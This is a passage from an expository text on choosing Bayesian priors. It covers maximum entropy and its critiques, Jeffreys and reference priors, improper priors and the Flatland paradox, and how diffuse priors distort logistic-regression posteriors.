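Jaynes accepted that real experiments may not match the maximum-entropy prediction. Suppose that Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities and Mr. B knows these and a third. Each gets a different maximum-entropy distribution, and Mr. A's will be wrong unless the third average happens to be the one he would have predicted. Mr. B may also be missing a constraint. If the constraints include all those that actually operate in the experiment, the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones to appear. If some are missing, the prediction can still hold, provided that they do not affect the frequencies. Jaynes's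 example of a failure comes from the physics of around 1900, when Willard Gibbs's method, in effect a maximum-entropy calculation, gave wrong heat capacities because it left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concluded that maximum entropy is most useful when it fails, because the failure reveals an unknown constraint. That is a good argument for physics, where experiments can be repeated. A prior for one programme's effect cannot be checked against repeated experiments, so a missing constraint can go unnoticed.

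### The consistency axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different route in 1980. They set out requirements for any method that revises a distribution to fit new constraints, on the principle that two correct ways of solving a problem should agree. In outline, there are four:

1. The result must be unique.
2. It must not depend on the coordinates in which we describe the problem.
3. For two systems about which we have separate information, treating them separately or together must give the same answer.
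4. Information about one subset of the possibilities must not alter the relative probabilities within another.

Shore and Johnson argued that the only method satisfying all four is to stay as close as possible to the starting distribution q in relative entropy, which means maximising −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). When q is uniform, this is Jaynes's rule.

Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, report a gap in their own proof. The axioms do not imply the result for discrete possibilities such as the faces of a die. Adding an axiom that the starting distribution must stay the same when the new information already agrees with it repairs the proof. Other mathematicians have reached the same rule from different axioms. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single principle of common sense is enough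 within a rather narrow setting.

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, finds that the uniqueness proofs either contain errors or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and identifies a wider class of acceptable rules. The uniqueness result is sensitive to Shore and Johnson's third axiom, which makes two dice independent if we have information about them but none about any connection between them. But having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none. If we require agreement only for systems that we know to be independent, a family of entropies, including Shannon's, satisfies this weaker requirement.

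The choice within this family affects the resulting distribution. Another member gives the same result as maximising −Σ pᵢ². For the die with average 4.5, that result is the third row of the table above, where a roll of one has probability 0.024, less than half of Jaynes's 0.054.

Caticha defends Shannon's entropy by also requiring the rule to be consistent for independent systems of different kinds and with the law of large numbers. These requirements single out Shannon's entropy, but whether they are demands of consistency or further assumptions depends on how much one thinks consistency covers. Even if we accept them, they select only the rule for processing constraints, and the resulting distribution still depends on the constraints.

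### From data to constraints

An analyst usually has data and has to construct a constraint on probabilities from them. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examines the usual method, which sets the expected value of a function equal to its average in the data. There are other methods, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory.

Two rolls of a die that show 4 and 5 average 4.5, and 20,000 rolls can have the same average. The usual rule turns both data sets into the same constraint, so maximum entropy gives a six the same probability, 0.347, in both cases. Yet a fair die could easily have produced the two rolls, neither of which is a six, while it is virtually impossible for a fair die to average 4.5 over 20,000 rolls.

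The analyst also has to choose which average to use. A contributor to *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an online discussion, imagines 100 die rolls in which 40 show a one or a two. Using that proportion as the constraint gives each of those two faces a probability of 0.20 and each of the others 0.15, whatever the average of the rolls was. Another contributor replies that the average is a premise, and that maximum entropy is correct for anyone who really knows it. The first contributor answers that people who build models from data never know such a statistic with complete confidence.

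If the data are rolls, Bayes' theorem can use them directly, but it needs a prior over the die's long-run frequencies. *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (Frieden, 1985) solves Jaynes's die this way and finds answers that differ radically from the maximum-entropy one and are much more probable. For a simpler comparison, suppose a three-faced die has a long-run average of exactly 2.5. The possible frequencies of one, two and three lie on a line from (1/4, 0, 3/4) to (0, 1/2, 1/2). A flat prior along this line gives the midpoint, (0.125, 0.250, 0.625), as the probabilities for the next roll, whereas maximum entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

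*On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle* defends the maximum-entropy solution to an example that Neapolitan and Jiang considered problematic for the method, arguing that this solution has the stronger objective basis in information theory. That basis is the count of sequences, which strongly favours maximum entropy when the constraint comes from many repeated rolls. But neither answer starts from a neutral position. They differ because the flat prior spreads probability evenly over points on the line, while maximum entropy spreads it evenly over sequences of rolls. For three faces, the difference is below 0.02.

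### The conflict with conditioning

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more basic objection in 1971. Bayesian reasoning requires that a probability held today equal the average of the probabilities we might hold after learning something, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each. They argued that maximum entropy breaks this rule. Take a spinner numbered 1 to 7. With no other information, maximum entropy gives each number 1/7, or 0.143. Now suppose that we may learn the spinner's expected value. The revised probability of a 4 depends on what we learn:

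| Expected value learned | Probability of a 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.143 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.125 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.067 |

Learning the spinner's expected value can lower the probability of a 4 but never raise it. The average of that probability over the expected values we might learn therefore equals 0.143 only if we are certain beforehand that the expected value will be 4. The method thus commits us to certainty about the spinner's expected value, even though we began by claiming to know nothing about the spinner.

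Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, shows that this does not require a number exactly in the middle. For an ordinary die, the revised probability of face i is proportional to exp(λi), which is convex in i unless λ is zero. An average of such curves is also convex, and it can't have the same height at three or more faces unless all the curves are flat. The starting probabilities are the average of the revised ones and equal 1/6 at all six faces, so λ must be zero with certainty.

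Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, see no inconsistency. They argue that "the expected value is 4" and "I have no reason to choose one number over another" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, objects that this assumes the rule under dispute. The first statement gives information about the spinner, while the second means that we have none. Gage and Hestenes defend the rule differently, arguing that the equal probabilities already imply an expected value of 4. Friedman accepts this but replies that estimating 4 is not the same as being certain that the estimate will survive new evidence. He adds that finite evidence never fixes an expected value exactly, and that replacing the exact value with a range does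 not remove the conflict.

The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted and defended the conclusion, arguing that a prediction that is "certain" on incomplete data can still turn out wrong when better data arrive. Shimony replied with the example of a die about which we know only that it is a cube with one to six spots on its faces. Its centre of mass must be somewhere inside. If we are certain that the long-run average is 3.5, we give zero probability to every position of the centre of mass that would favour some faces enough to change the average, and those positions fill a large part of the die. A method meant to acknowledge ignorance would therefore rule out a die loaded in this way without any examination. Shimony attributed Hobson's version of the result to treating a lack of information about dependence between rolls as evidence that they are independent, the same step that Uffink later questioned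 in the consistency axioms.

A defender can say that "the expected value is 4.5" is a condition we impose on our own probabilities, not an event we might observe, so the rule about averages does not apply to it. This removes the contradiction, but an average of observed rolls is an event, and using it as a constraint then requires some other justification. Uffink accordingly holds that the choice of constraint rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy and conditioning conflict at all. For practical work, the objection seems decisive against inserting a sample average into the maximum-entropy formula and treating the result as a Bayesian update.

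### Continuous quantities and the measure m(x)

Shannon's derivation applies to a list of separate possibilities. For a density p(x), the obvious substitute is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, called differential entropy, and the table of familiar priors relied on it. Its value changes with the scale. The cube factory of the previous section, which makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, shows how much this matters. Here are two priors, each with its differential entropy calculated on two scales:

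| Prior | Entropy on the length scale | Entropy on the volume scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in edge length | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Flat in volume | 0.26 | 2.08 |

Each flat prior has the highest differential entropy on the scale where it is flat, so an analyst who maximises entropy without any constraint gets the prior that is flat on the scale used for the calculation.

Jaynes pointed out that the differential entropy formula does not result from any derivation. He started instead from a list of separate points, let them become ever more closely packed, and took the limit. The result is

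H = −∫ p(x) log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points in the limit. When we change the scale, p and m change by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. With constraints on averages, the maximum-entropy density becomes

p(x) = m(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z.

This corrects the formula but leaves open where m(x) comes from. Some problems begin with separate points, such as the sites in a crystal, and m(x) follows from them, but most do not. Jaynes considered the case in which we know only that x lies between a and b. The exponent then has no terms, so p(x) is just m(x), rescaled so that its total is one. The measure is therefore itself the prior for "complete ignorance" of x, and we need it before we can maximise entropy. Jaynes recognised this as the old ambiguity about ignorance, and described it as the shortcoming that had to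 be cleared up before maximum entropy could fully solve the problem of priors.

Constraints reduce the influence of m(x) without removing it. Suppose we learn that the factory's cubes have an average edge of 1 cm. A measure flat in length already has that average, so the prior stays uniform. A measure flat in volume is proportional to l², where l is the edge length, and the constraint multiplies it by exp(−2.54l).

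| m(x) flat in | P(edge ≤ 0.5 cm), no constraint | P(edge ≤ 1 cm), no constraint | P(edge ≤ 0.5 cm), average 1 cm | P(edge ≤ 1 cm), average 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Volume | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Once they know the average, the two analysts assign similar probabilities to an edge being at most 1 cm. They still disagree about very small cubes, because the average provides little information about them. The normal and exponential priors depend on m(x) in the same way. For example, a positive quantity with a known mean gets an exponential prior only if m(x) is constant on the scale of that quantity, an assumption left unstated in the table of familiar priors.

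Jaynes wrote that rejecting the idea of complete ignorance because nobody is ever completely ignorant would be as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. To find m(x), he used the same kind of symmetry argument as he did for Bertrand's chord.

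## Priors built from invariance or from expected learning

Jaynes defined a state of ignorance by the changes to a problem that should leave that state the same. Suppose we know nothing about where an object lies on a line, and a colleague measures the same position from an origin 5 metres further along. The colleague's problem has the same form as ours and neither of us knows more than the other, so Jaynes required us both to use the same prior density. Two other rules, from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the statistician José Bernardo, depend on how much an experiment's data can reveal about the unknown quantity.

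### Shifts and changes of unit

A location parameter θ shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape, as the true position does for a measurement with normal error. Let f be our prior density for θ, and let the colleague's value be θ + b. If the colleague also uses f, then

f(θ + b) = f(θ) for every b,

and only a constant density satisfies this.

A scale parameter σ stretches the distribution, as the standard deviation of a measurement error does. If the colleague works in other units, the colleague's value is aσ, and the rule for changing scale requires

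f(σ) = a · f(aσ) for every positive a.

Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the prior is proportional to 1/σ. This prior gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, whatever the units.

Both priors are improper, so a constant factor makes no difference, and we could require only that the two colleagues' priors be proportional. Jaynes's answer is unique because he requires them to be equal. Kass and Wasserman point out in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that many more priors meet the weaker requirement. Every power of σ does, and so does every exponential e^(cθ) for a location parameter. With a measurement x whose error has standard deviation 1, the exponential prior gives a posterior mean of x + c, so it shifts every estimate by c.

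Jeffreys had already proposed 1/σ for positive quantities, because the prior has the same form for σ, σ² and any other power. Jaynes objected that the parameter must also act as a scale in the distribution of the data. For example, we can rewrite any location parameter θ as a positive number φ by setting θ = φ − 1/φ, and the flat prior on θ then becomes 1 + 1/φ², not 1/φ.

In the cube factory, a prior proportional to 1/l, where l is the edge length, has the same form for length, face area and volume, so it seems to remove the need to choose between them. But it has infinite mass near zero, so it doesn't define a probability that the edge is at most 1 cm unless we add a smallest possible edge. With a smallest edge of 0.1 cm the probability is 0.77, and with 0.01 cm it is 0.87. Even after we measure a cube, no posterior exists without a smallest edge, because a ruler with normal error could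 give a reading of 1.0 cm for an edge close to zero, and so the likelihood stays positive there. The edge length shifts the ruler's reading, so for this measurement it is a location parameter.

Jaynes also applied the method to a success rate θ. He imagined a large population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about θ. Everyone then learns the same new fact, which multiplies each person's odds θ/(1−θ) by the same factor. If the population is in a state of "total confusion", the distribution of beliefs should look the same afterwards. The odds therefore behave like a scale parameter with prior 1/odds, and converting this to θ gives

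p(θ) ∝ 1 / (θ(1−θ)).

This is the Haldane prior, the improper prior from the first section that sometimes leaves no posterior. Jaynes defended it with the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, we conclude that the other samples will too, but the uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. After that one success, the Haldane prior puts nearly all the weight near θ = 1. After one success and one failure, its posterior is uniform. Jaynes concluded that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, and the Haldane prior suits someone who doesn't.

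Jaynes accepted that nobody is as ignorant as these derivations assume, since moving any earthly problem from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would change it. He used the densities from these derivations as the measure m(x) for maximum entropy.

### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Jeffreys published a rule that needs no transformation group, only the probability of the data. It uses the Fisher information,

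I(θ) = E[ −d²/dθ² log p(y | θ) ],

where the average is over the data that θ would produce. The second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, so I(θ) is large where data separate nearby values of θ well. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to √I(θ).

The Fisher information also equals the average of (d log p/dθ)². If x is a one-to-one function of θ, the chain rule gives

d log p/dx = (d log p/dθ) · (dθ/dx), and so I(x) = I(θ) · (dθ/dx)²,

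√I(x) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dx|.

The last line is the rule for converting a density to a new scale. Two analysts who apply Jeffreys's rule on different scales therefore get the same prior and the same posterior.

For y successes in n trials, log p is y log θ + (n−y) log(1−θ) plus a constant. Minus its second derivative is y/θ² + (n−y)/(1−θ)². Since y averages nθ, the Fisher information is

I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1−θ) = n / (θ(1−θ)).

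Its square root is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1/2), which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, note that this prior is flat in the arcsine of √θ. On that scale, a trial of a given size measures the success rate with about the same precision whatever the rate is. On the scale of θ, the precision varies. With 100 patients, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.05 when θ is 0.5 and 0.01 when θ is 0.01. Jeffreys's prior gives more density to the values of θ that a trial can measure more precisely.

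For a location parameter the Fisher information is constant, and for a scale parameter it is proportional to 1/σ², so Jeffreys's rule reproduces the constant and 1/σ priors. In other problems, its prior can differ from Jaynes's. For events that occur at an unknown rate λ, Jaynes derived 1/λ by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds, while Jeffreys's rule gives 1/√λ. After three events in an hour, the posterior mean is 3.0 per hour with Jaynes's prior and 3.5 with Jeffreys's. After an hour without events, Jaynes's prior gives a posterior that cannot be normalized.

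A more serious objection is that I(θ) averages over data that did not occur, so the prior depends on the plan of the experiment. Suppose one team plans to treat ten patients and has one success. Another team plans to stop at the first success, which comes with the tenth patient. Both likelihoods are proportional to θ(1−θ)⁹, but the second plan has Fisher information 1/(θ²(1−θ)), which changes the prior. As a result, the posterior mean is 0.136 for the first team and 0.095 for the second. Anyone who thinks the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data has to reject at least one of these analyses. Kass and Wasserman describe a time-series model in which Jeffreys's prior depends on the length of the series.

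Kass and Wasserman recount that Jeffreys first treated probability as a unique logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, but later compared choosing priors to choosing units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. He did not end up claiming that his priors were the only correct ones. When the subjectivist Leonard Savage said that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?"

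### No successes in ten trials

The three default priors for a success rate are all beta distributions. The uniform prior adds two imaginary patients to the data, Jeffreys's prior adds one (half a success and half a failure), and the Haldane prior adds none. If a treatment fails in all ten patients, the posteriors are as follows.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% probability that θ is below | P(θ > 0.1) |
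|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 11) | 0.083 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(1/2, 10 1/2) | 0.045 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Haldane | none | none | none | none |

The posterior mean is also the probability that the next patient recovers, so that probability is almost twice as high under the uniform prior as under Jeffreys's. The choice of prior matters here because the data include no successes to outweigh the imaginary ones. If the tenth patient had recovered, the three means would have been 0.167, 0.136 and 0.100. Berger and colleagues give the example of 5 successes in 30 trials, where the posterior mean is 0.188 under the uniform prior and 0.177 under Jeffreys's. They call this difference negligible because the posterior standard deviation is about 0.07.

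In Jaynes's reading, the Haldane prior describes someone who doesn't know whether success is possible at all. Ten failures and no successes give that person no reason to think it is, so the posterior weight grows without limit near θ = 0, and the prior breaks down. This is a consistent description of that state of mind, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs a numerical estimate.

### Reference priors and expected learning

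In 1979 Bernardo proposed choosing the prior from which we expect to learn the most. The gain from data y is the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior, and the expected gain is its average over the data that the prior predicts:

∫ p(y) ∫ p(θ | y) log[ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ] dθ dy.

If the prior puts all its probability on one value, we learn nothing from the data and the gain is zero. Maximizing the gain therefore seems to favour priors that let the data determine as much of the conclusion as possible.

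Choosing the prior that maximizes the expected gain from a fixed number of patients does not work. With one patient, the expected gain is 0.193 under the uniform prior and 0.307 under Jeffreys's prior. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.693, when the prior gives probability 1/2 to the treatment always working and 1/2 to it never working, because one patient's outcome then shows which is true. Nobody would want this prior, and for larger samples the maximizing prior still typically puts all its probability on a few separate values that depend on the sample size.

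Bernardo's solution was to imagine repeating the experiment k times and letting k grow without limit. For a single parameter and a well-behaved likelihood, Kass and Wasserman give the expected gain from n observations as approximately

½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[ √I(θ) / p(θ) ] dθ,

where I(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation. Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). Expected learning thus leads back to Jeffreys's rule. The second term is also Jaynes's entropy for continuous quantities, with √I(θ) as the measure m(θ).

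The two methods separate when the Fisher information does not exist. Suppose that waiting times for a bus are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. The possible data then depend on θ, which breaks the derivation of Jeffreys's rule. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, proved a formula that still works:

p(θ) = lim f_k(θ) / f_k(θ₀) as k → ∞, with f_k(θ) = exp( E[ log p*(θ | y₁, …, y_k) ] ).

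Here p* is the posterior from almost any convenient starting prior, θ₀ is a fixed point, and the average is over k imaginary data sets that θ would produce. For the bus, the reference prior is 1/θ. If the longest of ten waits is 9 minutes, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the maximum is below 12.1 minutes.

### Several unknown parameters

For several parameters, Jeffreys's rule replaces I(θ) with the Fisher information matrix and takes the square root of its determinant. The prior is still invariant under reparameterization, but it often gives poor results. Berger and colleagues write that they know of no example with several parameters in which anyone has shown it to be satisfactory.

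For normal data with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the extended rule gives the prior 1/σ². With five readings, the resulting 95% interval for μ is 17% narrower than the standard t interval, because the rule does not account for having estimated the mean. Jeffreys noticed that the problem grows with the number of means. With 30 readings and a common σ, the degrees of freedom under the rule would be the same whether the readings were used to estimate one mean or ten. He therefore treated the mean and standard deviation separately, which gives the prior 1/σ and the usual t interval.

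Invariance can lead to different priors, depending on which transformations we use. Switching from centimetres to inches multiplies μ and σ by the same factor, and a prior that keeps its form under such switches and under shifts must be proportional to 1/σ². Jaynes instead stretched the spread of the data around the mean without rescaling the mean, and so derived 1/σ. Both priors can be taken to represent ignorance of location and scale, and most statisticians choose 1/σ because it gives better results.

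The problem can persist no matter how much data we collect. Suppose a laboratory measures each of n blood samples twice, with the same unknown error variance σ² for every measurement. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from each pair's own average, which is about nσ². Kass and Wasserman report that the extended rule gives a posterior mean for σ² of S/(2n−2), which approaches half the true variance as n grows. The rule's prior is 1/σ^(n+1), which favours small errors more strongly as n grows. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior mean is S/(n−2), which approaches the true variance.

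Berger and colleagues give an example with 1,000 cells and three observations, two in cell 240 and one in cell 876. Jeffreys's prior adds half an observation to every cell, so the 998 empty cells receive 499 imaginary observations. The two cells that contain all the data get a combined posterior probability of 4/503, or 0.008.

Reference priors avoid these failures by ranking the parameters in order of interest. The analyst finds a prior for the less important parameters with the important one held fixed, averages them out of the likelihood, and then maximizes expected learning about the parameter that remains. Changing the parameter of interest generally changes the prior.

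In the example with 1,000 cells, suppose we take each cell's probability in turn as the parameter of interest. The reference posterior for a cell with x of the three observations is Beta(x + 1/2, 3 − x + 1/2). Its mean is 0.625 for cell 240, 0.375 for cell 876 and 0.125 for each empty cell. Each mean might be defensible for a question about one cell, but the 1,000 means add up to 125.75. The cells' probabilities must add up to 1, so no single distribution can have all these means. For analysts who care about all the cells, Berger and colleagues recommend a compromise that adds 1/1,000 of an observation to each. The means are then about 0.5 for cell 240 and 0.25 for cell 876, with the remaining 0.25 spread over the empty cells.

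Even with one parameter, Jeffreys's rule can conflict with Bayesian updating. Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, considers pairs of normal measurements with known means and variances and an unknown correlation ρ. The sum and the difference of each pair are independent, so an analyst could process either first.

| Data used to derive the prior | Jeffreys's prior for ρ | Density at ρ = 0.5 relative to ρ = −0.5 |
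|---|---|---|
| Sums | 1/(1+ρ) | 1/3 |
| Differences | 1/(1−ρ) | 3 |
| Both together | √(1+ρ²)/(1−ρ²) | 1 |

Once all the data are in, the likelihood is the same in each case, but the posteriors differ. Liu thinks formal priors are valuable mathematical devices that often give excellent answers, but that we should not read the resulting posterior probabilities as objective. For people without real prior information, Liu prefers methods that give upper and lower degrees of support.

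Many analysts try several rules for choosing a prior. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026), for example, uses a uniform, a Jeffreys and a reference prior for the same model. Comparing the results shows whether the choice of prior matters for the data, but agreement among the priors does not mean that any of them is right. Kass and Wasserman trust Jeffreys's rules and their variants when the data are plentiful, but think it dangerous to rely on any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

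### Which improper priors are permissible

The usual defence of an improper prior is that it approximates a proper one. The real range of θ is bounded, we don't know exactly where the bounds lie, and we hope that their position makes no difference. Berger and colleagues turned this hope into a condition that a prior must meet to count as a reference prior. They call a prior permissible if

1. the posterior is proper for every possible data set, and
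2. for some sequence of ever larger bounded ranges, the posterior from the prior cut off at the bounds approaches the posterior from the full prior, on average over the data that the cut-off prior predicts.

The average in the second condition is essential. For any fixed data set, the cut-off posteriors approach the full one whenever the full one is proper, so without the average the condition would admit almost any prior. For example, it would admit a flat prior on the positive whole numbers θ when x is θ/2 rounded down, 2θ or 2θ + 1, with probability 1/3 each. Given x, the flat prior leads to a probability of 2/3 that θ is 2x or 2x + 1, although this is true only a third of the time. The prior 1/θ meets both conditions and removes the conflict.

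### The Flatland paradox

The statistician Mervyn Stone published a more famous case in 1976. Somebody tosses a four-sided die with faces a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ an unknown number of times and records the results. Whenever a toss is the inverse of the last symbol on the record, they erase that symbol instead of writing the new one. We don't see the final record, θ. They then toss the die once more under the same rule, and we see the resulting record, x. We want to know whether the last toss erased a symbol.

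Unless θ is empty, exactly one of the four faces erases its last symbol, so an erasure has probability 1/4. If x is "a b", then θ was either "a", followed by a toss of b, or one of three longer records, "a b a", "a b b" and "a b a⁻¹", followed by an erasure. Each of these four records gives x with probability 1/4, so a flat prior over records gives each a posterior probability of 1/4, and the posterior probability of an erasure is 3/4. It is also 3/4 for every other x except the empty record, for which it is 1. An analyst with this prior would therefore always give an erasure a probability of at least 3/4, although its probability is at most 1/4 whatever θ is.

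The flat prior here follows from invariance, in the same version of the theory that gives 1/σ for the normal distribution. There are 4 records of length 1, 12 of length 2 and in general 4·3^(ℓ−1) of length ℓ, so a prior that is flat over records gives length ℓ a weight proportional to 3^ℓ. Druilhet (2018), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, traces the paradox to this weighting. If x has length k, θ has length k−1 without an erasure and k+1 with one. The tosses alone favour no erasure by 3 to 1, but the prior gives length k+1 nine times the weight of length k−1, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of an erasure.

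Druilhet removes the paradox with a prior that is flat over length and gives equal probability to all records of the same length. The posterior probability of an erasure is then 1/4 for any x with at least two symbols. This prior, which is the reference prior when length is the parameter of interest, is also improper, so improperness alone does not cause the paradox.

Replacing the flat prior over records with a proper one does not help much. If we spread the probability equally over all 118,097 records of up to ten symbols, two-thirds of it falls on records with exactly ten. When x has ten or eleven symbols, θ must have been shorter than x, so the last toss cannot have been an erasure. These cases balance the others, so the probabilities are correct on average, as they must be with a proper prior. But an analyst who sets the limit at millions of symbols to be safe, when the true record has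 only thousands, will still report a 3/4 probability of an erasure whatever the last toss was.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (October 2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, proved that a permissible prior is never strongly inconsistent, which rules out all paradoxes of this kind. A prior is strongly inconsistent if, for some event, the posterior probability given any possible data set exceeds the event's probability under any parameter value by a fixed margin. The flat prior in Flatland has a margin of 1/2. Berger and colleagues had suggested the result in 2009 on the basis of examples.

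The proof uses the fact that, under any proper prior, an event's posterior probability averaged over the data equals its probability averaged over the parameter. In Flatland that average is at most 1/4, while the flat prior's posterior probability is never below 3/4. So the two posteriors must differ by at least 1/2 on average, however closely the proper prior resembles the flat one. The prior limited to ten symbols comes very close to this minimum, because its posterior differs from the flat prior's by 3/4 in two-thirds of cases and hardly at all in the rest.

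The converse does not hold, so a permissible prior can still mislead. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié take a measurement x with normal error of standard deviation 1 and the prior 1 + e^θ for the true value θ. Over repeated measurements, the true value exceeds the measurement exactly half the time, but the posterior probability that it does is always above 1/2. That probability is 0.71 when x is 0 and 0.84 when x is 5. It gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 for very negative x, so it does not exceed 1/2 by any fixed margin, and the prior is permissible.

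The same example refutes a conjecture from the 2009 paper that the choice of bounded ranges does not matter. With ranges from −n to n, the truncated posteriors do not approach the full posterior on average, because most of the prior's mass lies next to the upper bound. With ranges from −e^(2n) to n, they do approach it, because nearly all the mass lies far to the left, where the prior is almost flat and the bounds have little effect. The definition requires only one sequence of ranges that works, so satisfying it gives no assurance to an analyst who knows that the true value lies in a roughly symmetric range.

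## How a flat prior distorts a posterior

Few analysts will ever meet a problem like Flatland, but a flat prior can also push the answer a long way in more common problems, such as estimating a treatment effect, a proportion or regression coefficients. This can happen when the analyst draws inferences about a function of the parameters, when the data are noisy compared with the effects under study, or when the analyst compares models. Because much software accepts only proper priors, analysts often use a normal distribution with a very large standard deviation instead of an exactly flat prior. This usually gives nearly the same posterior and causes the same problems.

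### A wide prior on the log-odds

Statisticians often replace a success rate θ with its log-odds, log(θ/(1−θ)), which is convenient in a regression because it can take any real value. A rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a rate of 0.99 has 4.6 and a rate of 0.01 has −4.6. Suppose an analyst who wants to be vague gives the log-odds a N(0, 100²) prior. The range from −4.6 to 4.6 is tiny compared with the standard deviation, so it gets only 3.7% of the probability. The rest goes to success rates below 0.01 or above 0.99. On the scale of θ, the density is low across the middle and rises steeply near 0 and 1.

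A prior that is exactly flat on the log-odds, the Haldane prior, gives no proper posterior when a treatment fails in all ten patients. The N(0, 100²) prior does give one, but that posterior puts 91% probability on a success rate below one in a million, compared with about 0.001% under a flat prior on θ. Ten failures are almost as likely at a success rate of one in a thousand as at one in a million, so the relative probability of the two rates comes almost entirely from the prior. The result therefore depends on the standard deviation, which the analyst chose only because it was large. A standard deviation of 10 would have given 21%, and 1,000 would have given 99%.

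Regression makes this worse because the log-odds are a sum of several terms. In *Logistic regression models*, Newman, Villa and King (2025) show that a normal prior with variance π²/3 (standard deviation 1.81) on a single coefficient makes θ roughly uniform. With p standardized covariates and an intercept, the variances add, so the log-odds have p + 1 times that variance. With eight covariates, the prior probability that θ lies between 0.01 and 0.99 falls from 99% to about 60%. Newman and colleagues therefore divide the variance of each prior by p + 1.

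They compared this prior with N(0, 1000²) on both coefficients, using simulated data with one covariate. With 15 observations, the 95% posterior intervals from the wide prior contained the true slope in 78% of 100 data sets, against 93% for the narrower prior, and the wide prior's posterior mean had about five times the average squared error. With so few observations, the covariate sometimes separates successes from failures almost perfectly. The likelihood then barely falls as the slope grows, and a prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 is too wide to keep the slope estimate from becoming very large. With 50 observations the two priors covered the slope about equally often, and with 100 they performed almost the same. With three covariates, however, the wide prior's intervals covered the true coefficients only about 90% of the time at 50 observations.

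Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, warn that diffuse priors on individual parameters can imply a highly informative prior on a function of those parameters, and that users do not always notice. One of their examples models the probability of coronary heart disease as a function of age, with a N(0, 25²) prior on both the intercept and the slope. At age 50, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1,250, so the prior gives only a 0.3% chance that the probability of disease lies between 0.01 and 0.99.

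Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, reexamined the same examples and found less cause for worry. They objected that nothing justifies the standard deviation of 25, and that giving the intercept and the slope the same prior ignores the scale of age, which multiplies the slope by about 50. They then fitted the same kind of model to 200 Swiss banknotes to predict from a note's length whether it is counterfeit.

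| Prior on intercept and slope | Posterior mean of intercept | Posterior mean of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 3.5 | −0.02 |
| Normal, standard deviation 25 | 19.0 | −0.09 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 137.6 | −0.64 |
| Normal, standard deviation 900 | 237.2 | −1.11 |
| Flat | 236.4 | −1.10 |
| Jeffreys | 237.2 | −1.10 |

The flat prior, Jeffreys's prior and a normal prior scaled to the covariates give estimates close to one another and to the maximum-likelihood estimates of 233.3 and −1.09. Kamary and Robert conclude that standard default priors give stable results and that the problems come from particular proper priors.

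The table supports them on that point, but it also shows that calling a prior "vague" means little without units. The intercept is the log-odds for a note of length zero, which is far from any real note, so fitting the data takes an intercept above 230. That is more than nine standard deviations from the mean of an N(0, 25²) prior. The same prior is far too narrow for the banknotes and far too wide for the risk of heart disease at 50.

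Kamary and Robert's other reanalysis supports Seaman and colleagues more than its conclusion suggests. In four simulated regressions with 36 observations each, switching between two priors for how much the coefficients vary between regressions changed the coefficients by less than 0.1, but their estimated standard deviations were about 0.4 under one prior and 2.3 under the other. Kamary and Robert consider this natural, because the data contain little information about those standard deviations. That is true, but an unnoticed prior does the most damage in this situation, since the data usually outweigh the prior on a quantity that they measure well. Kamary and Robert do commend the suggestion to look at the prior on derived quantities, provided that one has some intuition about those quantities.

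### A hundred means and their sum of squares

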